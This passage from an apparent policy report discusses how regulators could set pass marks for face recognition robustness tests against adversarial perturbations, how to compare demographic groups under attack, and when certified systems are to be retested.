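An absolute limit, such as an FNIR under attack below 5%, is the easiest to understand, and a regulator can relate it to the number of wanted people the system would miss. EU law already uses absolute limits for ordinary accuracy. The European Commission's decision on the Entry/Exit System requires an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05% for face verification, and an FNIR below 1% at an FPIR of 0.1% for searches that combine face and fingerprints. The decision sets no limit for searches by face alone, and none of its limits concern attacks.

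It is hard to choose a limit for white-box attacks. Ordinary networks in RobFR typically failed after changes of less than 2 levels, while adversarially trained networks made far more mistakes on clean photographs. A strict limit at 8 levels might therefore exclude every accurate product, but a limit that current products could meet might be too lenient to protect anyone. Absolute limits are more realistic for attacks transferred from freely available networks, because some systems already resist these attacks fairly well.

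A limit on how far accuracy may drop from its level on unaltered images isolates the harm done by the attack, so a provider isn't penalised because the test photographs are difficult. But it favours systems that already make many errors on unaltered images, because they have less accuracy to lose. The ISO/IEC draft's rule that providers fix and justify the threshold in advance doesn't remove this problem. A regulator that uses such a limit should also set a minimum accuracy on unaltered images.

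With a reference system, the product has to do at least as well as a named network under the same attack methods. The regulator doesn't have to guess what is achievable and can replace the reference as defences improve. The ISO/IEC draft also says that testers should use some measures only to compare models, including Lipschitz-based estimates of the smallest damaging change. However, a product can beat a poor reference and still be easy to fool, and providers would object whenever the regulator chose a harder reference.

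Comparing a product with a reference system needs its own statistics. Suppose a tester attacks both systems on the same 1,000 pairs, each from different people. The product alone fails on 60 pairs and the reference alone fails on 90. The product's error rate is 3 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points. Pairs on which both succeed or both fail don't affect this difference, so a test made up mostly of very easy or nearly impossible pairs will reveal little about which system is better.

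The last option is disclosure without a pass mark. Providers would publish their error rates at several perturbation budgets, and customers would decide what is good enough. This avoids setting an arbitrary pass mark and would produce the data a regulator needs to choose a better one. It also fits what eu-LISA calls evaluation. But conformity assessment has to end in a decision. A police force could also buy a system with very high published error rates, and the people it wrongly identifies would have no say in the purchase.

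The pass mark should probably depend on the attacker. For attacks that outsiders can run with published software, it makes sense to set an absolute limit on both kinds of search error and a minimum accuracy on clean images. For white-box attacks, disclosure and comparison with a reference are more defensible until laboratories have tested enough products to know what counts as a good result.

### Differences between demographic groups

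Error rates differ between demographic groups even without an attack. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a consensus that face recognition is less accurate for women, who often have higher false match and false non-match rates. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that using a single threshold can produce different error rates across groups. Other things being equal, dodging attacks should be easier for a group whose same-person scores lie closer to the threshold.

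The evidence under attack is thin, and much of it concerns other tasks:

| Source | What the researchers tested | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairDeFace* (2025) | Methods for hiding identity, including Fawkes perturbations | Hiding worked least often for Black people, especially men, with most methods | Most methods visibly replace or alter the face |
| *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* | Identity attacks on general AI models | Success of up to 62% within some groups, but no more than 29% in any pairing with Black celebrities | At most three people per racial group |
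| *Two-Face* (2021) | Image filters applied before gender and age detection | Black and Indian people were at a disadvantage with Microsoft and Face++, and East and Southeast Asian men with Amazon | No identity matching |
| *FIDA* (2026) | A backdoor planted in a network | Success of 99.1% to 99.7% in four groups | Nearly every attack worked, so a gap could hardly appear |

*Face-Off* also mentions that even large perturbations of some minority faces didn't transfer to commercial services. Together, these results don't establish which groups are most at risk from pixel perturbations, but they do show that a test could miss a difference if almost every attack succeeds, because all groups would look equal. The laboratory should therefore compare groups at perturbation budgets where some attacks succeed and others fail, or compare their smallest successful perturbations.

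The test should also report impersonation results separately by the attacker's demographic group and by the target's, because the target may be the person the police arrest. Attackers are likely to choose targets who resemble them. Saha and Sim succeeded mainly when attacker and victim shared traits such as race and gender, and *Face-Off* found that embeddings of people of the same race or gender lie closer together. Random pairs would often differ in both, so a test that used them would probably understate the risk.

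Comparing groups takes many more people than calculating a single overall score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15%, a laboratory needs nearly 700 independent trials in each group. With six groups and two attack goals, that is more than 8,000 trials for each attack. A smaller test could still apply the same upper limit to every group, which would at least prevent a good average from hiding a very poor result for one group.

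### When to test again

Certificates for biometric products usually apply to one version and expire after a set time, as eu-LISA explains. This makes sense for robustness, because even modest changes to a product can affect its results. BioLab entered two detectors with the same design in the 2025 competition, but trained them for different lengths of time and set their thresholds to suit different arithmetic. One wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean images and the other 16.98%.

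Updates to commercial products can be much larger. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor, says its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors in NIST's visa-border test than the version it submitted in 2025. That is an improvement for travellers, but it doesn't show whether the new version is easier or harder to attack.

A full retest should follow any retraining or replacement of the network, since either can change its weaknesses completely. A smaller test may be enough for other changes:

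| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New face detector, alignment or image compression | Digital attacks that go through the whole system |
| New threshold outside the tested range | Scoring of the saved images, plus new attacks near the new threshold |
| Different hardware or arithmetic | A sample of all attacks, then the full test if the results differ |
| Gallery larger than the one tested | Both search error rates at the new size |
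| A much stronger published attack | That attack, even if the product hasn't changed |

When the system changes, the laboratory should compute new perturbations unless only the threshold or gallery size is different. Images made for the old version may fail to fool the new one simply because it has different weaknesses.

Routine monitoring can't replace these tests. The Entry/Exit System's rules require eu-LISA to measure accuracy at least once a month, using ordinary travellers. An update could make the system much easier to attack without changing those monthly figures. The ISO/IEC draft links higher risk to more frequent checks during operation. For a police watchlist, a yearly attack test would be a reasonable starting point, with extra tests after any of the changes in the table.
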